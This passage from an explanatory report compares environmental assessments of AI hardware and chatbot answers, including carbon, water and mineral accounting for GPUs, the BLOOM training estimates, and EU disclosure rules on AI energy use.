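The mixed schedule would probably save minerals too. López-Rauhut and colleagues' totals imply about 104 g of antimony equivalent for a server and 8 g for a card. Replacing both every four years uses 28 g a year, while the mixed schedule uses about 14 g. This is one of the few choices here that lower both carbon and mineral depletion.

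Old cards can also share work with new ones. *GreenLLM* (2024) splits the job of answering requests between a new A100 and an older T4 or V100, and the carbon saving grows as the old card's expected life rises from five to ten years. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) found that extending a T4's life matters most on clean grids.

Reusing second-hand cards raises the question of how much of their manufacturing carbon to assign to the second owner. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which runs a 70-billion-parameter model on used V100s, gives an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound spreads the manufacturing carbon over the card's longer life and adjusts for cards that fail early. The lower bound assigns the second owner none, on the grounds that the card already exists. As with recycled metal, both owners must use the same rule.

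Reusing hardware can raise emissions even when the hardware is free. An owner in Iowa who runs the old 400-watt card instead of buying the efficient one avoids 142 kg of manufacturing carbon once, but emits an extra 720 kg every year. Reuse therefore suits clean grids and light workloads, though it saves metal wherever the card runs.

### How long AI servers stay in service

All these calculations depend on how long AI hardware lasts, and there is little evidence about this. Lees-Perasso and colleagues found no reference study of graphics card lifetimes in AI. The operators they asked gave lifetimes of two to four years. They also cite a supercomputer with 18,688 graphics processors, retired in 2019, whose processors lasted about three years. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* assumes five years, and Google's assessment of its own chips assumes six. Large cloud companies have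 announced replacement cycles of five to six years for their servers, while component warranties often last only three.

These numbers refer to different events. A card can fail, outlive its warranty, lose its value in the accounts, or become too slow to justify the electricity it uses. López-Rauhut and colleagues still had a working card more than ten years after its release in 2015. One working card in a laboratory doesn't show how many others failed, but it shows that retirement and physical failure can be years apart.

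Operators could settle much of this question by publishing at what age and why they retire each hardware model. Failure rates by age and workload would show how much heavy use shortens hardware life, and therefore whether a 100% utilisation target saves any metal.

Resale records matter just as much, because the formula leaves out what happens to the old card. If its buyer would otherwise have bought a new card, the resale avoids making one, which offsets much of the impact of making the replacement. If the buyer would have bought nothing, both the old card and its replacement are now in use. Running the old card at full use in Iowa would emit about 1.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year from electricity alone, ten times the carbon embodied in the new card.

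## Why two assessments of the same thing can disagree

Two assessments can disagree before anyone applies a weight. In the replacement example, a new card in France made up for its manufacturing carbon in nine months with one figure for French grid electricity and in 3.7 years with another. Such disagreements can be larger than those that weights cause. Switching between the four weight sets in the Large 2 comparison changed water's weight relative to carbon's by a factor of up to 17, while the water figures that Google and Mistral AI have published for one chatbot answer differ by a factor of 173.

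### Google's 0.26 mL and Mistral AI's 45 mL

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used power readings from the servers that run Google's Gemini assistant. They found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh of electricity, emitted 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent and consumed 0.26 mL of water. Mistral AI reports 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent and 45 mL of water for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat.

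Elsworth and colleagues describe their water figure as orders of magnitude lower than the 45 mL, but the two companies did not count the same things.

| | Gemini | Le Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt, length not published | Answer of 400 tokens |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Water at the data centre | Included | Included |
| Water at power plants | Excluded | Probably included, as in most LCAs |
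| Making the hardware | Included for carbon, excluded for water | Included |
| Emissions from electricity | After credit for clean-power purchases | Local grid |
| Training and the user's device | Excluded | Excluded |

Google calculates its water figure by multiplying the electricity used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling overhead, by the company's average WUE of 1.15 litres per kWh. The result, 0.22 Wh × 1.15 mL per Wh = 0.25 mL, matches the published figure apart from rounding. It includes only water used on site at the data centre.

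Figures from other studies can fill in part of what is missing. The table adds them one at a time.

| Step | Water per answer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Google's figure | 0.26 mL | – |
| Add evaporation at power plants, at 3.5 litres per kWh | 1.1 mL | 4.2 times |
| Add water for making the hardware | 1.6 mL | 1.5 times |
| Raise the electricity from 0.24 to 3.3 Wh | 22 mL | 14 times |
| Remaining gap to Le Chat's figure | 45 mL | 2 times |

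The siting study of American AI servers implies the 3.5 litres for power plants there. With the United Nations University's world average of 9.9 litres, the second row would be 2.6 mL. The hardware step uses the ratio from Desroches and colleagues' chat answer, in which manufacturing added 61% to the water used for electricity. That ratio comes from scarcity-weighted litres, so it is only a rough guide. The 3.3 Wh is the most electricity that Le Chat's 1.14 g of emissions allows on a grid that emits 345 g per kWh, the average for Google's data centres in 2024.

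Water use from power plants and hardware accounts for a factor of about six. That part of the gap comes from what each assessment counts, since Gemini's servers cause the same kinds of water use. The factor of 14 for electricity is harder to interpret and probably has several causes.

One possible reason the assessments disagree is the length of the answer. Electricity use rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens a model generates. Google does not publish the number of tokens in its median prompt, but if the median Gemini answer had 200 tokens, length would explain a twofold difference.

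Age may matter more. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times as much electricity in May 2024 as it did a year later, which works out to about 8 Wh in May 2024. They attribute most of the fall to better models and software. Mistral AI released Large 2 in July 2024, so the model's 3.3 Wh would have been low by Google's standards at the time.

The remaining factor of two could come from a cleaner grid or from power plants that evaporate more water. On a grid emitting 170 g per kWh, 1.14 g of carbon would correspond to 6.7 Wh, enough electricity to close the gap. But Mistral AI writes that its GPUs often run in regions with carbon-intensive electricity, which makes the second explanation equally plausible. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing where the GPUs run.

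### Medians, means and extra answers

Google's published figure is an unusual kind of median. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average electricity per prompt for each model behind the assistant, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. They prefer this to a mean because a few long answers, or models that few people use, can distort a mean from one month to the next.

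The median energy use is a fair way to describe a typical prompt but a poor way to estimate a total. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 60 go to a small model at 0.24 Wh each, 30 go to a larger one at 1 Wh and 10 go to a reasoning model at 5 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.94 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would understate the total almost fourfold.

Mistral AI calls its figure per answer "marginal", which in economics would mean the extra impact of one more answer. But the figure includes a share of hardware manufacturing, and one more answer on existing servers requires no new hardware. The figure is closer to an average that leaves out training.

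Even measurements of the same model can differ widely. Two benchmarks put Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters at about 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt. One reason is that some benchmarks send a model one prompt at a time, which leaves most of the chip idle, while commercial services process many together. Google's own figure is 0.24 Wh per prompt, including cooling, ordinary processors and memory, and machines on standby. It falls to 0.10 Wh if it counts only the AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres.

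Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.3 mL of water. Both numbers are close to Google's, but he did not explain what they include, so the agreement is weak evidence for either company's figures.

### Which electricity to count

Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid where the servers are. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company buys under contract, so a company that pays for wind power can count that power's emissions instead of the grid average.

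In 2024, Google's electricity averaged 345 g CO2e per kWh based on the local grids and 94 g after accounting for its clean-energy contracts. The published estimate of 0.03 g for a Gemini prompt uses the lower factor, and includes 0.023 g for electricity and 0.010 g mostly for hardware. With the local-grid factor, the same prompt would emit about 0.09 g. Le Chat's 1.14 g is about 35 times Gemini's published figure, but about 12 times when both use local-grid factors.

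The choice between market-based and location-based emission factors also affects trends. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions from electricity per prompt fell 47-fold in a year. Google's market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 g that year, while its location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 g. On a location-based count, the drop would have been about 35-fold, almost all of it from using less electricity.

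Supporters of market-based accounting argue that it rewards companies for financing clean power. Critics reply that a contract does not change which plants run at night, when the servers still draw power. Market-based accounting also double counts clean power if one company claims a wind farm's output while its neighbours use a grid average that includes the same wind farm. Publishing both figures takes a company almost no extra effort, and Elsworth and colleagues give enough information to calculate both. Buyers comparing suppliers should use the location-based figures, as Mistral AI and AFNOR's method also recommend, because they can learn little about the efficiency of a supplier's models from its contracts.

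Assessments can also differ in whether they use average or marginal electricity. An attributional LCA gives each user a share of the grid's average emissions, while a consequential LCA estimates what changes because of a decision, such as which power plant must generate more when a new data centre opens. Falk and colleagues chose the attributional approach to describe present impacts and because non-specialists find it easier to follow.

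Attributional and consequential assessments can give very different results. Training BLOOM used about 433 MWh of electricity in France. At the grid average of 57 g of CO2e per kWh, that is 24.7 tonnes. If a gas plant emitting 450 g per kWh (an assumed figure) had supplied all the extra demand, the total would be 195 tonnes, about eight times as much. Attributional results add up to the grid's real total when everyone uses them, so they suit annual reports and comparisons between products. They are less useful to a ministry deciding whether to allow a new data centre, because the plants that respond to new demand often differ from the grid average.

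### Two counts of BLOOM's training

Sasha Luccioni and colleagues published the best-known carbon assessment of BLOOM in 2023. She also co-authored the A100 study by Falk and colleagues, who compared their results with hers. The comparison covers only the graphics cards and their electricity.

| | Luccioni and colleagues | Falk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 433 MWh | 432 MWh |
| Carbon per kWh | 57 g | 90 g |
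| **Emissions from electricity** | **24.7 t** | **38.9 t** |
| Embodied carbon of one card | 150 kg | 141 kg |
| Working life of a card | 6 years, 85% in use | 3 years, 100% in use |
| Useful hours per card | 44,676 | 26,280 |
| Embodied carbon per GPU-hour | 3.4 g | 5.4 g |
| **Emissions from hardware** | **3.64 t** | **5.8 t** |
| Total | 28.3 t | 44.7 t |

The electricity figures are nearly identical, so the difference in emissions comes from the grid factor. Falk and colleagues think the 57 g covers only electricity generated in France. If so, it leaves out losses in the power lines and trade with neighbouring countries, both of which their 90 g includes.

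Other estimates for French electricity widen the range. BLOOM's electricity would emit 9.4 tonnes at the 21.7 g per kWh from the Lucie 7B assessment and 46.7 tonnes at the 108 g from ADEME's GPU study. Part of this fivefold difference reflects real changes in the French grid, because the studies cover different years. The rest depends on what each emission factor includes.

Falk and colleagues estimated a slightly lower footprint for each card than the earlier study did, but their hardware total is 59% higher because they spread that footprint over three years instead of six. They also assumed higher utilisation, which offset only part of the increase. With the earlier study's lifetime and utilisation, their total would fall from 5.8 to 3.4 tonnes, slightly below the earlier 3.64.

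Hardware makes up 13% of the total in both studies, and Falk and colleagues treat the similar results as support for earlier carbon estimates. But the matching share is a coincidence, because two unrelated assumptions had effects of similar size. A different grid factor raised emissions from electricity by 57%, and a different hardware lifetime raised emissions from hardware by 59%. The comparison supports the estimate of embodied carbon per card (141 and 150 kg) much better than it supports the totals.

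Widening the boundary changes BLOOM's footprint by more than either assumption. Arcep collects the published figures, all at 57 g per kWh:

| What the total includes | Tonnes CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Electricity of the graphics cards | 24.7 |
| Electricity of all the equipment, including cooling and networks | 39.3 |
| The same, plus manufacturing | 50.5 |
| The same, plus testing, evaluation and debugging | 123.8 |

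The first row uses the 24.7 tonnes from the earlier comparison instead of the 30 tonnes in Arcep's own entry. Arcep's entry labels 433 MWh as the servers' consumption, although the cards alone used that much. The 30 tonnes fits that figure only if someone added about 20% for overheads.

All four totals for BLOOM's footprint are correct, though the largest is five times the smallest. Manufacturing adds 11.2 tonnes in the third row, of which the graphics cards account for 3.64. A study of graphics cards alone would miss the manufacturing of the other equipment, which adds about twice as much.

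### Spreading training over the users

An assessor who wants a complete figure for one answer has to add a share of the impact of training. The usual method divides the impact of training by the number of answers the model gives before the developer retires it, which nobody knows in advance.

Large 2 shows how much emissions per answer depend on the number of answers. If users received 4.1 billion answers, the most that the company's mineral figures allow, the stages other than answering emitted 15,700 tonnes of CO₂e. That adds 3.8 g to each answer, more than three times the 1.14 g that Mistral AI publishes. Spread over 41 billion answers, the same emissions would add less than 0.4 g to each. A popular model therefore has lower average emissions per answer than an unpopular one with the same training. That average is accurate, but it gives developers a reason to forecast high demand.

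AFNOR's formula avoids a forecast by assigning the impact of initial training to one year of service, so the result depends on which year is assessed. A model that lasts three years looks worse in its first year than in the other two unless the assessor spreads the training impact evenly, which again requires guessing how long the model will last.

Dividing up the footprint of training is harder when one model derives from another. A developer may train a large model and then use its answers to teach a smaller, cheaper one, which is called distillation. If an assessment assigns all of the original training to the large model, the small model's footprint per answer looks very low. If it assigns all of that training to both, it counts the same emissions twice. Splitting the training by the number of answers each model gives would avoid both problems, but only the developer has those counts,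 and for open models that anyone can download, nobody does.

Google and Mistral AI both leave training out of their figures per answer entirely. That is defensible for a user deciding whether to send one more question, because the training has already happened. But such figures are a poor basis for choosing a supplier for several years, because steady demand pays for the next model.

### One A100 and eight H100s

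Nvidia reports 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent for its HGX H100, while Falk and colleagues report 127.6 kg for an A100. Both figures cover emissions from mining to the factory gate. Most of the tenfold gap arises because the HGX H100 is a board with eight graphics processors. Its footprint per processor is 164 kg, which is still 29% more than the A100's.

The table uses the shares in both studies to divide the carbon among the parts. The Nvidia column covers an eighth of the board, and rounding accounts for small differences in its total.

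| kg CO2 equivalent per GPU | Nvidia, H100 | Falk and colleagues, A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, memory and other chips | 110 | 113 |
| Cooling parts | 30 | 5 |
| Circuit board | 1 | 8 |
| Assembly | 14 | Not separate |
| Everything else | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 164 | 128 |

The chips account for nearly the same carbon in both columns, so the difference between the totals comes from cooling, assembly and smaller parts. Much of that difference arises because Nvidia's figure covers a complete board, including its cooling and the networking that connects the processors, while the A100 figure covers a single card.

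The agreement on chips is suspicious because the H100's chips ought to have a larger footprint than those of the A100 that Falk and colleagues took apart. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, twice as much as that A100, and its processor comes from a more advanced and energy-intensive manufacturing process. The estimates probably agree because they rely on different data. Nvidia used supplier figures and the commercial databases ecoinvent and Sphera, while the A100 study used NegaOctet. When the ADEME team applied its NegaOctet-based model to an H100, it got about 200 kg for the processor and memory, compared with Nvidia's 110 kg for all the chips.

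The two estimates for nearly the same chips therefore differ by a factor of 1.8. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the databases, from Nvidia's better knowledge of its suppliers, or from assumptions about how many processors fail in production. This is because Nvidia does not publish its modelling choices in enough detail, and Falk and colleagues published their parts list and metal measurements but not the database factors they multiplied those by.

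Commercial databases are hard to avoid because few researchers can visit a chip factory. The best available remedy is to publish the inventory, so that anyone with a licence for another database can rerun the calculation. Reporting results by component also helps. Without the shares for chips and cooling, a reader of the two totals would have concluded that the H100's chips have a larger footprint than the A100's.

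### What 61 studies measured

Differences like these would matter less if many studies covered each stage, because outliers would stand out. *From Cradle to Cloud* found thin coverage when it sorted 61 works by the stages they substantively analyse. One work can appear in several rows.

| Stage | Works out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | 20 |
| Data centres and other infrastructure | 25 |
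| Collecting and preparing data | 5 |
| Experiments before the final training | 8 |
| Training | 31 |
| Adaptation after training | 0 |
| Answering requests | 36 |
| End of life | 8 |

Adaptation after training includes distillation and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular task. None of the 61 works treats adaptation as a separate stage. Each round is usually small, but thousands of organisations may fine-tune the same popular model, and according to the review, the total could rival the original training. The eight works on experiments also matter because testing and debugging more than doubled BLOOM's total.

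The coverage of impacts is narrower still. The review's table of metrics has 36 entries for energy and 27 for carbon, but only 10 for water and 7 for assessments of several impacts together. The table counts explicit figures separately for each stage and then adds them up, so a study that reports water for both training and use counts twice. Fewer than ten separate studies may therefore report water, and the review's text gives only an upper limit of 20% of the works.

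The review also found that assessors often fill gaps with default values. Many assume a PUE between 1.5 and 1.8, while Google's average is 1.09. Using 1.8 instead of 1.09 raises the electricity estimate for the same computing work by 65%. Some authors report GPU-hours without saying whether they mean one card or a whole cluster.

### What companies have to disclose

Disclosure rules could replace many of these assumptions with data. So far the binding ones mostly concern energy.

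The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centres with more than 500 kW of computing power to report each year to a European database. A 2024 delegated regulation sets out what they report, including total electricity, electricity used for computing, water input, drinking water, reused heat and renewable energy. The scheme uses these figures to calculate PUE, WUE, the share of energy reused and the share of renewable energy. Operators must also report renewable power generated on site separately from power they claim through contracts or certificates, which helps readers check market-based claims.

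The European scheme's WUE measures the water a site takes in, whereas Google's figure of 1.15 litres per kWh measures only the water it consumes. Elsworth and colleagues say Google consumes 80% of the water it withdraws, so the same data centres would report about 1.4 litres per kWh under the European definition. The scheme does not collect data on carbon emissions, minerals or e-waste. Arcep says that participation is incomplete and that chipmakers and AI developers remain largely outside any structured data collection.

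Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document the known or estimated energy consumption of each new model or, if they don't know it, the computing resources they used. They give this documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, so the rule would not apply to a model such as Lucie 7B.

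Large companies also report on the environment under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which a recent amendment narrowed to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Each report covers a whole company, so it can't provide the footprint of one model.

Standards and guidance cover more impacts than the laws do, but nobody has to follow them. ISO and IEC have issued a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 20226, which provides information and contains no requirements. Besides L.1410, the ITU has published Recommendation L.1801, which deals specifically with AI, including how to compare two AI systems, or an AI system with a non-AI alternative.

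*IA generative, comment quantifier les impacts ?* (2026), a July statement from the French agency ADEME, calls on public authorities to support a common, standardised method and make sure companies apply it properly. Until one exists, the agency recommends AFNOR's guidelines and a French framework for the ecodesign of digital services, which could quickly become the basis of a tool for identifying better-designed AI services.

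Arcep wants national telecoms regulators to collect environmental data along the whole AI supply chain, using powers in the EU's draft Digital Networks Act. It would make chipmakers publish carbon footprints and other environmental indicators for their products, and suggests mandatory environmental labels for AI services. Model developers would disclose a model's size, the hardware, and where and for how long they trained it. These four facts overlap closely with those Morand and colleagues needed for their estimates.

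The European Commission is studying a label for the energy use and emissions of AI services, and in April 2026 it opened a consultation on measuring them. France already requires applicants for funding from its France 2030 innovation programme to estimate the impact of their AI model with Green Algorithms, an online calculator for energy and carbon.

The table gives the position in mid-2026.

| Rule or guidance | Carbon | Water | Minerals | E-waste | Binding? |
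|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centre reporting | Energy and renewable share only | Yes, on site | No | No | Yes, above 500 kW |
| AI Act documentation | Energy or computing only | No | No | No | Yes, for most general-purpose models |
| France 2030 funding | Yes | No | No | No | For applicants |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | No figure required | No figure required | No figure required | No figure required | No |
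| ITU-T L.1410 | Yes | Optional | Optional | Disposal stage, but no weight | No |
| AFNOR SPEC 2314 | Yes | Yes, medium priority | Yes | Described in words | No |
| ADEME, 2026 | Common method, no list of indicators | As for carbon | As for carbon | As for carbon | Proposal |
| Arcep, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for data centres | Possibly, from chipmakers | Not specified | Proposal |

No binding rule in the table covers minerals or e-waste. The gap extends beyond Europe. Nature and People Foundation's white paper *AI and Environment* (2026) compares regulation in countries including China, India, Russia and the United States, and lists disclosure, water and the use of models after training among the main gaps.

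The rules would also have done little to settle the three disagreements. The AI Act's disclosure rules cover electricity use, the one quantity on which the two BLOOM studies agree. The studies differ on the grid factor and on the lifetime and utilisation of the cards, and no binding rule requires developers to disclose any of these. European data centre reports could provide the on-site water use of a building that runs Le Chat, but not one model's share of it or the water evaporated by the power plants that supply the building. Settling the disagreement over chips would require factory data that only chipmakers have, and only Arcep's proposal would cover them.

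A common standard could set the boundaries and allocation rules, but whoever writes it will affect the results. According to Arcep, France's competition authority warns that standards can favour particular companies and wants a balance of private and public representatives in the bodies that draft them. For example, a rule that counted only on-site water would favour an operator that cools with electricity from power plants that use a lot of water.

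The Commission announced in October 2025 that it would soon ask European standards bodies to develop common reporting on the energy use of AI. The AI Act requires a progress report on that work by 2 August 2028.
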